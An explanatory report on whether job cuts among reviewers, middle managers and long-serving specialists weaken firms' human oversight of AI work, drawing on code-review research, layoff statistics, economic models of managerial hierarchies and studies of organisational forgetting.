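# Job cuts and the human capacity to oversee AI work

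## What does it take to oversee AI work in a firm?

Human oversight of AI means understanding a process that an AI system carries out and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing the system's output for errors. In a firm, several people usually share this work. The employee who gives the AI a task does some of it, as do colleagues who examine the result, and managers and experts step in when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. Few of them have "oversight" in their job title, so a firm that gives work to AI and then cuts jobs can lose a check on the AI's work that it had never formally listed.

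The arrangement is clearest in software development, because checks there leave a written record. Coding agents (AI systems that plan, write and test code over many steps with little human input) also already produce a large amount of finished work in the field.

### One change, from request to use

Stripe's *Minions*, a February 2026 account of the coding agents that the payments company built for its own engineers, traces the steps of a single change. An engineer describes a problem in a thread on Slack, a workplace chat service, and tags the agent. The agent starts on a machine with no access to the internet or to live systems, reads the thread and any linked documents, and writes the code. Automated checks then run on the code, first locally in less than five seconds and then with a selection from more than three million tests. If tests still fail, the agent gets one more round. It then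 prepares a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that goes to review before anyone merges it into the main version.

Nobody needs to intervene between the Slack message and this point. The engineer who made the request now reads the result and either gives the agent further instructions or asks another engineer for a review. When Stripe published the second part of its account, it was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that people had reviewed but that contained no human-written code. These changes go into a codebase that handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year.

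Suppose the agent was asked to correct how a fee is rounded in one country and got it wrong. The requester knows what the change was for, so has the best chance of noticing that the agent solved a different problem. The tests catch the error only if a tester or engineer thought of that case. The second engineer reads the code without the requester's assumptions and may remember another service that relies on the old figure. A specialist in payments or compliance may know that a partner bank requires a rounding rule that isn't in the code. The team's manager probably never reads the change, but decides who reviews what, how much time they get and whether an objection holds up the release. If the error gets past all these checks, the customer finds it on a bill.

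Some errors get through the early steps. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke part of how nearly all users view their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone into the codebase.

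Job cuts can reach three kinds of staff in this sequence. Reviewers, including testers, examine output item by item. Middle managers assign the checking, protect time for it and settle disputes over it. Specialists hold institutional knowledge, which is what an organisation's people know about its systems, history and exceptions. Much of it is unwritten. One person may fill two of these roles, and a small firm may have no specialists.

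Other fields divide the work in a similar way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that flags bleeding in head scans. A radiologist checks the tool's finding for each patient, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. The radiologist can correct one report, but only someone who sees many reports together can notice that the tool has grown worse for a whole group of patients.

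### What code review does

The second engineer's step is called code review, in which someone other than the author examines a proposed code change. It descends from the code inspections of the 1970s, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. In the lighter modern form, reviewers read the changed lines on their own screens and comment on them, the author answers or revises, and the reviewers approve or reject the result. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes a page for each proposal that gathers the discussion, the test results and the altered files.

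Many teams require at least one approval before merging code. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot, the company's AI assistant, for a change is treated much like an author and cannot give a required approval for it; another reviewer must. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's own approval toward the required number, for a whole organisation or only for chosen files. If a team turns it on and requires only one approval, a pull request could meet the requirement without a human reviewer.

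If the only purpose of code review is to find faults, less would be lost without it than the name "review" suggests. In 2013 Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, sorted 570 review comments from teams at Microsoft. Finding defects was the top reason developers gave for reviewing, yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors. Another 29% were about making code tidier or more readable. A count of comments doesn't measure how many faults reviewers missed, and one comment about a security hole may matter as much as a hundred about layout. Still, years before coding agents existed, Bacchelli and Bird warned teams against relying on review for quality assurance.

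Their survey also suggests that reviews are better when reviewers know the files. Of 873 developers and testers, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more likely to expose a subtle fault. So two teams with the same number of reviewers can differ widely in what they catch.

Review is also one way people get to know the files. Managers told Bacchelli and Bird that they used it to teach junior staff and to prepare "backup developers" for code that only one or two experts understood. *Implicit Mentoring* (2022) found that 27% of pull requests in open-source projects contained at least one comment that both asked for a correction and explained the reason for it. A senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) keeps such comments short and links to the documentation so that the junior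 can read further.

There are signs that AI is reducing what people learn from code review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents agreed that review now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Respondents split almost evenly on whether review had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the codebase. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a causal theory from what practitioners have written, describes a loop in which shallow review passes on less knowledge, and people who have learned less become worse reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that agents can write explanations on demand and update the documentation at every merge, and that this is more reliable than a busy colleague's passing remarks. That is plausible for knowledge already in the code or documents, but less so for unwritten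 knowledge such as the partner bank's rounding rule. Juniors would also have to read the explanations to benefit from them.

### Demand, capacity and the gap

The number of reviewers is a poor measure of oversight unless one also knows how much work there is to review and how risky it is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for describing these factors. The paper is about companies that use AI to develop AI, but the terms also apply to other work.

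**Oversight demand** is how much oversight a body of work needs, given its volume, its error rate and its stakes. **Oversight capacity** is the ability to oversee: expertise, staff time, tools and authority. The **oversight gap** is the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight that people actually achieve:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula leaves out capacity because, as Chan and colleagues stress, capacity limits the oversight a firm can achieve but does not guarantee it. A firm with able reviewers may still skip the review, to save money or through negligence. Headcount is therefore weak evidence of the size of the gap. A firm can have a wide gap even if it keeps all its experts, and cutting people whose checking had long been a formality may make no difference.

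Chan and colleagues list several ways automation could instead narrow the oversight gap. AI can take over routine tasks and leave people more time for oversight, though they note that a company may spend that time on faster development. Agents leave logs and written reasoning, which an auditor can search more easily than a colleague's memory. A firm can also monitor an agent continuously, which few employees would tolerate. AI tools may eventually check work better or more cheaply than people do, and more capable systems may make fewer errors, which would reduce the need for oversight.

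Chan and colleagues list more ways that AI could make oversight harder than ways it could make it easier. AI may make more errors than people, or errors that are harder to notice. It produces more work per hour, all of which may need review. People who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot problems, and a faster pace can lead to careless decisions. Companies may also decide that they need fewer people, which leaves fewer to oversee the work. Job cuts are therefore one of many possible causes, and most of the others apply even if nobody loses a job. Chan and colleagues present both lists as possibilities, and propose 14 metrics that companies and others could use to check which are true.

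### What a reviewer needs

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lists five conditions a reviewer needs to turn capacity into oversight: expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection. Where these are missing, a firm has what the article calls "fictional human oversight", in which a person signs off without the practical means to judge. It is a perspective article and does not estimate how common this is.

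Gaube and colleagues draw a similar set of requirements from research on how people supervise machines. An overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also be able and willing to act, and an effective intervention must be available. They add coordination, which becomes a problem when several people share the job. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

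A reviewer's willingness to block a change depends a good deal on the workplace. One developer told Newman and colleagues that coworkers in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned a target of three merged pull requests a week. Under such a target, a reviewer who blocks a change makes it harder for a coworker to meet the target, and gets no credit for stopping a fault from reaching customers.

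A job cut can take away any of the five conditions. So can other changes that leave every job in place.

| What a reviewer needs | How a job cut can remove it | How it can run short with no cut |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The remaining staff inherit the leavers' reviews | Agents send more work to the same reviewers |
| Expertise | The person who knew the system leaves | Staff write less code themselves and know it less well |
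| Evidence | Nobody remains who can say why the system works as it does | The author cannot explain a change that an AI wrote |
| Authority | The manager who could stop a release leaves, and nobody inherits the power | The firm lets an AI's approval count in place of a person's |
| Protection from pressure | Staff who fear the next round of cuts object less | Managers raise output targets because AI writes faster |

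There is already evidence for some entries in the right-hand column. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said they now more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. In *Balancing AI tensions*, an article from the software research programme DORA, Baolin and Harvey report that developers often spend the time they save writing code on auditing and verifying it.

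### Telling cuts apart from volume

A hypothetical team shows how the two causes combine. Ten engineers each have eight hours a week for review, which is within the range the median respondent reported to Newman and colleagues. If a careful review takes 40 minutes, the team can handle 120 pull requests a week, so there is no gap as long as no more than 120 arrive.

Now coding agents double the flow to 240 pull requests a week. The team can still handle only 120, so the gap is 120 a week before any layoffs. If the firm then lays off three of the ten, the effect on the gap depends on who leaves. If the other seven keep working at the same pace, they handle 84 and the gap grows by 36, to 156. If the three who left knew the code best, and everyone else now needs a full hour for each review, the seven handle only 56 and the gap grows by 64, to 184.

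Cutting jobs does not always widen the gap. If an AI tool shortened a careful review to 20 minutes without loss of quality, the seven remaining engineers would handle 168 pull requests. The gap would be 72, smaller than the one ten engineers faced without the tool. If the three who left had never reviewed anything, their departure would not have changed the gap.

In real teams, pull requests differ in risk, and people do not use every review hour well. But the example separates two effects that tend to occur together, since a firm may adopt coding agents and cut staff in the same year. If more errors then reach customers, the doubled volume of work might have caused most of them, even though the layoffs seem the obvious cause. Researchers need to establish whether job cuts widen the oversight gap beyond what the growing volume of AI work does alone. The most direct test would compare teams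 whose AI output grew by a similar amount, but only some of which lost reviewers, managers or specialists.

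## Which jobs have firms cut, and was AI the reason?

To tell whether job cuts weaken oversight, researchers need to know which jobs firms have cut. The most widely quoted US layoff figures record how many jobs employers plan to cut and the reasons they give, but not what work those jobs involved. Evidence about managers comes mostly from payroll records, surveys and job advertisements, while evidence about reviewers comes mostly from news reports on individual companies.

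### The monthly count of announced cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month. The November total was 75,321, up 71% from October and the highest since May (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 3 December 2026). Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of these cuts, or 28%, according to the trade publication Human Resources Director (*AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026).

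From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. That was about 21% of all the cuts they announced. Total announced cuts fell 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, partly because the federal cost-cutting drive known as DOGE had raised the 2025 total. DOGE accounted for 293,753 cuts that year, according to CME Group (2025). If those are excluded, the 2026 total is still about 21% lower than the 2025 total.

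The series counts announced job cuts and records the reasons employers give. Nobody verifies the reasons, and some announced cuts never happen. The monthly figures also vary sharply. AI-attributed cuts rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, but a few large employers can cause a jump like that without any change in what AI can do. In November Procter & Gamble announced that it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030, and gave AI as one reason. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably accounts for much of the November increase.

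Challenger publishes totals by industry, state and reason, but not by role. Product supply means making and shipping goods, so most of the Procter & Gamble workers are unlikely to review AI output. Insurance may be different, because claims handlers and underwriters are the people who would notice a wrong automated decision. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions. The count doesn't show whether Allstate is cutting claims handlers and underwriters.

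### Amazon, Block and Meta

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told investors that the cuts were about culture and were not really driven by AI, at least not yet. A few months earlier, he had told staff that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts early in 2026. It described this second round as a way to remove layers of bureaucracy and "increase ownership", according to QOSHE's *White-collar payrolls have now contracted for 31 straight months* (2026).

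Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, or 40% of its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. He told shareholders that the business was strong and that AI tools, together with smaller and flatter teams, had changed what it takes to build and run a company. But Block had roughly tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2023, so some of the cut may have reversed earlier hiring.

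Meta laid off about 10% of its employees in May 2026. The layoffs were part of a much larger plan, according to the software engineer and newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who cites a Reuters investigation in *The Pulse*. In January, Meta's leaders had decided that AI should take over much of the company's daily work, supervised by smaller teams. An internal presentation described three to five people doing the work of 10 to 20. Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round of layoffs, due in November, hours before the first began. Around the same time, Meta moved another 20% to 30% of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to labelling data for AI training.

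The internal documents are better evidence of motive than a public statement because they weren't meant for investors. Meta's leaders evidently believed that AI would let much smaller teams do the same work. That doesn't mean they were right, and *The Pulse* reports that some teams that lost 30% to 40% of their people struggled with the workload.

### Managers

Gusto's *The Manager Mass Exodus* points out that most labour-market data do not identify people who manage others. Gusto runs payroll for small and medium-sized employers and can see who reports to whom. In its records for 8,500 small businesses, the number of workers per manager rose from a little over three in 2019 to nearly six in 2025. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) quotes a Gusto economist who says that much of this happened through attrition, with another manager taking on the team when one left.

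Surveys by the polling company Gallup suggest a more uneven change. Harter reports in *Span of Control* that the average number of people per manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, while the median stayed at five or six. A growing minority of teams with 25 or more people pulled up the average.

Figures for job advertisements show a larger fall than figures for jobs. Quartz reported, using data from the analytics firm Revelio Labs, that US advertisements for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than at their peak in April 2022. But an analysis of more than 20 million white-collar workers found that US public companies had reduced their middle managers by only about 6% since the end of 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks*. Both figures can be true because a firm that stops replacing managers cuts its advertisements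 at once, while its existing managers leave gradually.

Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?*, which summarises a Washington Post analysis of decades of census data, however, describes white-collar management as still growing. The number of front-line supervisors, such as foremen and team leads, has fallen since peaking around 2000. Part of that decline is relabelling, since employers now call many supervisors "managers" without much change to their pay or duties. Slack-Jorgensen (2025), in *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed*, also found that middle managers are a growing share of the US workforce. Job titles do not reliably show who has the authority to delay a release, so these figures cannot settle whether firms have lost that authority. The Gusto and Gallup figures partly avoid this problem because they count the people who report to a manager, whatever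 the manager's title.

AI is unlikely to have started this trend. Advertisements for middle managers peaked seven months before the release of ChatGPT, and at small firms the change began in restaurants and hospitality, where employers faced higher wages after the pandemic. AI could still speed it up. Axios mentions research in which employees asked an AI tool questions they would once have asked their manager, which freed some of the manager's time. But Revelio Labs suggests adopting AI may increase the need for people who coordinate work. It found in March 2026 that the share of middle-management advertisements in which employers asked for leadership skills had risen by 3.2 percentage points in a year.

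Larger teams leave managers less time for each person's work. Gallup found that 97% of managers also do tasks of their own, which take up a median of 40% of their time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 24 hours for managing, or four hours per person in a team of six and two hours in a team of twelve. Harter argues that a talented manager who gives useful feedback every week can keep a large team engaged, so larger teams may not always do harm. But Gallup measured how engaged employees felt, not how many errors they or their managers caught.

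### Reviewers, annotators, moderators and testers

None of these datasets counts lost reviewers. Payroll data lists an engineer who spends eight hours a week on code review only as an engineer, so if that engineer leaves, the loss of those reviews goes unrecorded. The available evidence comes from companies where checking was somebody's main job.

Meta's risk reviewers are the clearest case. For years, employees checked new features before release for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of dangerous content. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an immediate decision from an AI system. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex ones, but the documents showed it was also considering automation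 in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta laid off staff in its risk organisation in October 2025. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer, told employees that the company had moved from custom manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process, and that the results had become more accurate and reliable. If he was right, the layoffs did not reduce Meta's oversight much. To judge whether he was, an outsider would need to know how many serious risks each process missed.

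Data annotators label examples for AI training and grade a model's answers, so they check AI output before it reaches the public. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 annotators, roughly a third of the team. The company said it would expand its group of specialist annotators tenfold. So xAI was replacing generalists with specialists, which could improve the checking even if fewer people did it. Meta's decision to move engineers into data labelling also suggests that AI developers still want skilled human judgement, though it took those engineers away from the teams that maintained Meta's own products.

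Content moderators have lost jobs to both automation and relocation. In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred jobs in Britain at risk, mainly in moderation. It was relying more on automated removal, but also concentrating the work in fewer offices and using outside contractors. A job cut in London may therefore continue elsewhere, and the number of British cuts overstates how much human checking TikTok gave up.

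Cuts among software testers are harder to trace to AI. Official US statistics treat testing as an occupation, so the number of testers is easier to follow than the number of code reviewers. But many companies had handed testing to developers and automated test suites long before coding agents arrived. Microsoft, for example, merged many of its testing jobs into general engineering roles in the mid-2010s. A fall in the number of testers could be part of that older trend, and it doesn't necessarily mean that a firm tests less.

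### Specialists

Experts are also hard to count because senior employees aren't necessarily the ones who know a particular system. Live Data Technologies, which produced the figures on public companies in Becker's Hospital Review, found nearly 5% fewer senior executives than at the end of 2021. But few executives could explain why a piece of software handles one partner bank differently from the rest, and the only person who can might be an engineer with no staff and a modest title.

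In a voluntary buyout, an employer pays people to resign. It risks losing staff it wants to keep, because it decides who gets the offer but not who takes it. Payments often rise with years of service, which makes the offer most attractive to the longest-serving employees. Layoffs can also drive away people the employer wanted to keep. *The Pulse* argues that Meta's cuts prompted some of its best engineers to look for work elsewhere, since they could find it most easily.

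A team can also lose an expert who stays at the company. Some of the engineers Meta moved to data labelling had been central to their old teams, and they took their knowledge with them. Layoff statistics would not include that loss, because Meta still employed them.

### The case that AI is a pretext

Critics use the term "AI washing" for presenting ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI. Crediting AI makes a company sound efficient, whereas admitting that it hired too many people or expects weak sales may alarm its investors. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, disputes accounts of mass replacement by AI because she finds no sign of it in employment figures. The article suggests testing a company's claim by asking whether it can name the work that AI has changed. If it cannot, the cuts look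 much like ordinary cost-cutting.

Some companies link job cuts to AI but deny that they are replacing people with it. In 2026, the software company Monday.com announced that it would cut more than 600 jobs, about 20% of its staff, and linked the plan to an "AI-driven growth strategy". Its co-chief executive then wrote that the aim was not to reduce costs or replace people with AI (McEachran, 2026, *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*).

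Firms can also cut jobs because of AI without using AI to do the work. Axios suggests that big technology companies have cut managers partly to save money while they spend huge sums on AI. Such cuts leave the remaining staff with fewer colleagues but not necessarily more AI output to check, whereas when AI takes over a team's work, the need for oversight may rise just as the people who could provide it leave. The Challenger count includes both kinds of cut under "AI".

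Wider labour-market data show little sign that AI is replacing workers on a mass scale. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026. In the week of the Challenger report, new claims for unemployment benefit fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). A Federal Reserve study, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), found no reduction in total job advertisements at the firms or in the industries that had adopted more AI.

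Some evidence does suggest that AI played a part. Finance, insurance, information and professional services normally add jobs outside recessions, but over three years they cut jobs on net while the economy grew, as Axios reported in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). AI can do much of the work in these sectors. However, the timing weakens the link. By April 2026 white-collar payrolls had fallen for 31 months in a row, so the decline began in the second half of 2023, well before coding agents were widely used. AI may have prolonged a decline that something else started.

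Total job numbers can also hide changes in the kinds of work people do. Liu and Webber analyzed all job advertisements together and warn that particular occupations may still have suffered. In Gusto's payroll data, businesses with fewer than ten employees grew by an average of 10% in the year after they adopted AI, compared with similar businesses that did not, while larger ones saw no change in headcount. But the small firms mostly hired hands-on workers, such as therapists and cooks, rather than administrative staff, according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). An insurer that replaced 50 claims reviewers with 50 salespeople would have the same headcount but far fewer people to notice a wrongly refused claim.

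## What do managers and long-serving experts know that AI work depends on?

Losing a manager or an expert weakens oversight only if that person knew something that the AI and the remaining staff do not. Economists studied what such people contribute long before generative AI. Some treat managers as the people who solve problems that others cannot. Others measure how much a firm's work suffers when experience fades or experienced staff leave.

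### Managers as handlers of exceptions

The standard model of how firms divide knowledge between workers and managers comes from Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Learning takes time and money, so it would be wasteful for every employee to learn how to solve every problem. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to a manager, who learns to solve the rare ones for the whole team. In 1924 Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said that routine details never reached him and that he worked hard "but on exceptions".

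The manager's time limits the size of the team. Suppose each worker meets one problem per period. Let z stand for what a worker knows and F(z) for the share of problems that this knowledge solves. The worker passes up the remaining share, 1 − F(z), and each of those problems costs the manager h periods, whether or not the manager knows the answer. One manager can then serve n workers:

n = 1 / (h × (1 − F(z)))

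Suppose a period is an hour, the manager spends 15 minutes on each exception (h = 0.25), and workers pass 20% of their problems to the manager. Each worker then uses 0.05 of the manager's time, so one manager can serve 20 workers. If AI triples the number of problems each worker meets and nothing else changes, each worker uses 0.15 of the manager's time, and the number of workers one manager can serve (n) falls to about 7. If the firm kept all 20 workers under one manager, they would send 12 exceptions an hour, and the manager would have time for only four.

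Either of two changes could bring the team back to 20. Workers with AI might solve more problems themselves and pass about 7% to the manager instead of 20%. Or AI might prepare each case so well that the manager needed five minutes instead of 15. Payroll data from Gusto show that managers' teams have grown in recent years. In this model, that makes sense only if exceptions have become rarer or quicker to settle, or if managers had time to spare.

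The right team size also depends on what is at stake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which applies research on human organisations to delegating work to AI, notes that critical tasks may justify close and expensive oversight, while routine ones need less. A firm that uses the same ratio of managers to staff everywhere is likely to check some work too little and other work too much.

### When nobody notices the exception

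In Garicano's model, workers know when they cannot solve a problem. That assumption is reasonable for a clerk who sees an unfamiliar type of claim and asks someone about it. But an AI system may produce a wrong answer that reads as well as a right one. If the clerk accepts it, the problem never reaches the manager, even if the manager knows enough to catch the error.

Suppose each worker still meets three problems an hour with AI, and the AI gets 20% of them wrong, but workers recognise only half of those errors and refer them to their manager. One manager can now serve about 13 workers, who handle about 40 problems an hour. The manager settles four of these, and another four wrong answers go out to customers. The arrangement looks efficient because the manager's team has nearly doubled from seven and the manager is keeping up with the queue. When staff refer fewer problems, the AI may be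 solving more of them, or staff may be missing more of its mistakes.

Managers can look for such errors by checking work that nobody has flagged. But under the formula, they spend all their time on problems that workers bring them. If the manager in the example kept a quarter of each hour for spot checks, the team would have to shrink from 13 to 10.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds confident errors to Garicano's model. The AI's capability level sets the range of tasks it can attempt. Its rate of confident errors is separate and does not automatically fall as capability rises. Workers or experts have to spend time checking and correcting the AI's output, and they can check only what lies within their own expertise. A firm therefore has to keep some of the knowledge that the AI seemed to replace in order to verify the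 AI's work.

If AI carries out workers' tasks by itself, a firm does best with fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can catch errors without sending everything to an expert. If AI instead helps workers with their tasks, the firm can hire people who know less. In all the arrangements that Xu and colleagues analyse, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. Where AI does the workers' tasks, for example, the firm at first needs fewer workers, but its experts still get about as many hard cases. Later, better-trained workers refer so few cases that each expert can support a larger team.

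Xu and colleagues therefore warn firms against removing layers of management early, since this could create bottlenecks in handling exceptions and controlling quality just when expert oversight matters more. They cite Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by roughly 9–10% within six quarters, mainly by hiring less, while senior employment hardly changed. This finding fits the model but doesn't test whether the need to check AI output caused the pattern. The model also doesn't specify when the turning point comes, so a firm can't use it to tell whether cutting managers now would be too early.

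### Hierarchies with AI in them

A second model gives more support to firms that want fewer experts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to a hierarchy of "workers", who do routine tasks, and "solvers", who help with the exceptions. The agents all have the same fixed level of knowledge and can fill either role. Computing power is plentiful in the model, so human time limits how many teams can form.

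If AI knows about as much as a worker, it takes over routine tasks and moves some people into problem-solving. The most knowledgeable problem-solvers turn to supporting AI-driven work, and the remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable people. Junior staff can therefore lose access to an expert who is still at the firm. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved the juniors.

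If the AI knows as much as a solver, the result reverses. The AI answers questions from the least knowledgeable workers, some human solvers return to routine work, and the rest support larger teams. In that case, a firm could remove a layer of experts and produce more.

But Ide and Talamàs's model leaves out confident errors. When nobody in the model can solve a problem, the firm produces nothing, whereas a real AI system may give a wrong answer that someone then uses. The model also assumes that a firm can see exactly what everyone knows, so it always knows whom to ask. The model is therefore a better guide to how firms might divide work than to how many mistakes they would catch.

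In both models, knowledge also falls on a single scale, so a solver knows everything a worker knows and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets AI and people each solve problems that the other cannot. This better describes a software team, where a coding agent may know a programming language better than any of the engineers but not know why the firm treats one customer differently. A manager can supervise such an agent without knowing more about every subject, as long as someone on the team knows what the agent doesn't.

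### What long-serving staff know

Much of what the agent lacks is institutional knowledge. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) distinguishes the memory of why a firm's systems work as they do from the practical understanding people gain by taking part in the work.

AI work depends on this knowledge both when someone gives the AI a task and when someone checks the result. In the earlier payments example, an engineer who knows the partner bank's rounding rule can include it in the request. If the request leaves it out, a reviewer who knows the rule can still catch the mistake. If the only person who knew the rule has left, no one can do either. Requests often leave such details out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how experienced people give incomplete instructions because they wrongly assume that others know what they know, and suggests that the same can happen when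 people delegate to AI.

Tests don't reliably make up for the loss of this knowledge. Rohde gives the example of a code change that follows the prompt and passes the local tests but breaks compatibility with older versions or breaches an audit requirement. The essay synthesises other research and contains no new data, so it explains how such failures arise but not how often.

Some of this knowledge is knowing whom to ask. *Downsizing in a Learning Organization* (Fisher and White, 2000) argues that organisations learn through networks of relationships, so a layoff can do damage out of proportion to the number of people cut. For example, a team of ten has 45 possible pairs of colleagues and a team of seven has 21, so losing 30% of the people removes 53% of the pairs. Many pairs exchange little, though, so losing three people who rarely talked to anyone might do almost no harm, while losing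 the one engineer everybody consulted could do a great deal. The article is theoretical and doesn't measure these losses.

### How quickly organisations forget

Researchers have tried to measure how fast organisations lose what they learn. The best-known case is American shipbuilding in the Second World War, when several yards built large numbers of cargo vessels to one standard design, the Liberty ship. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested whether a yard's past production still made it more productive months later. They treated knowledge as a stock that grows with each month's output and shrinks with time:

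K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge in month t, q(t) is that month's output, and λ (lambda) is the share of the previous month's stock that remains. If λ is 1, no knowledge is lost. Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated λ at about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would keep only about 3% of its knowledge after a year, since 0.75¹² is about 0.03.

Later research cast doubt on this estimate. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the original records in the US National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". Even in the 1990 study, hiring and firing did not significantly explain the loss. The shipyards are therefore poor evidence that a firm's knowledge disappears when its workers leave.

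A study of aircraft production gave a more moderate estimate of forgetting, though economists dispute that too. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. Lockheed needed fewer hours of labour per plane as it gained experience, but needed more again after it slowed production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its production experience each month, or 39% a year. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a later analysis of the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80, in which forgetting played a much smaller role once economists accounted for shortages of labour and parts. A factory waiting for parts also takes longer to finish a plane, which can look like lost knowledge in the data.

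Neither case separates the effect of people leaving from the effect of those who stayed getting out of practice. David and Brachet do so in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, using records of ambulance runs to trauma patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 that let them link performance to individual paramedics. They found that staff turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as the decline in individual paramedics' skill. This is more relevant to a firm cutting jobs than the shipyard studies are, because it suggests that keeping experienced people preserves knowledge even if some of them are out of practice. But ambulance crews do fairly similar work on every run, so the result may not hold for a specialist who is the only one who knows a certain system.

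Most studies of forgetting measure productivity, which is weak evidence of whether people catch errors. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), an earlier article on the shipyards, found that part of their productivity gain came from reduced quality. A team that merges more AI-written code per engineer might look more productive for the same reason. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined quality directly, using 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a carmaker, and found that forgetting affected the suppliers' quality gains. A fault that a firm has fixed may therefore return if people forget what they learned from it.

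### Layoffs, turnover and quality

Studies of layoffs and turnover are a more direct test, though almost all of them predate AI agents. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) combined 110 studies and found that organisations with more layoffs tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.17. The correlation was −0.15 for people who left by choice and close to zero for individual dismissals. The layoff correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation in performance, and some of it may arise because firms in trouble lay people off.

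In the 1990s Denmark introduced generous parental leave, and so many nurses took it that the number at work unexpectedly fell by 12%. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021) found that deaths among nursing-home residents aged 85 and over then rose by 13%. The drop in staff came from the leave policy, not from employers cutting jobs because business was bad, so the study is good evidence that losing skilled staff can do serious harm. It cannot show how much of that harm came from lost knowledge and how much from having fewer people to do the work.

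*Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment* (Bartel and colleagues, 2014), a study of nurses in a large US hospital system, comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. It measured nurses' experience on a particular unit separately from their general qualifications. Patients did better when nurses had worked on the unit longer, and the team performed worse when an experienced nurse left. A replacement with the same training would not have had the same knowledge of the unit. Evidence from computing is thinner. The newsletter post *Organizational Memory Loss* mentions a 2025 study of IT projects at 94 US federal agencies, in which staff turnover significantly disrupted outcomes.

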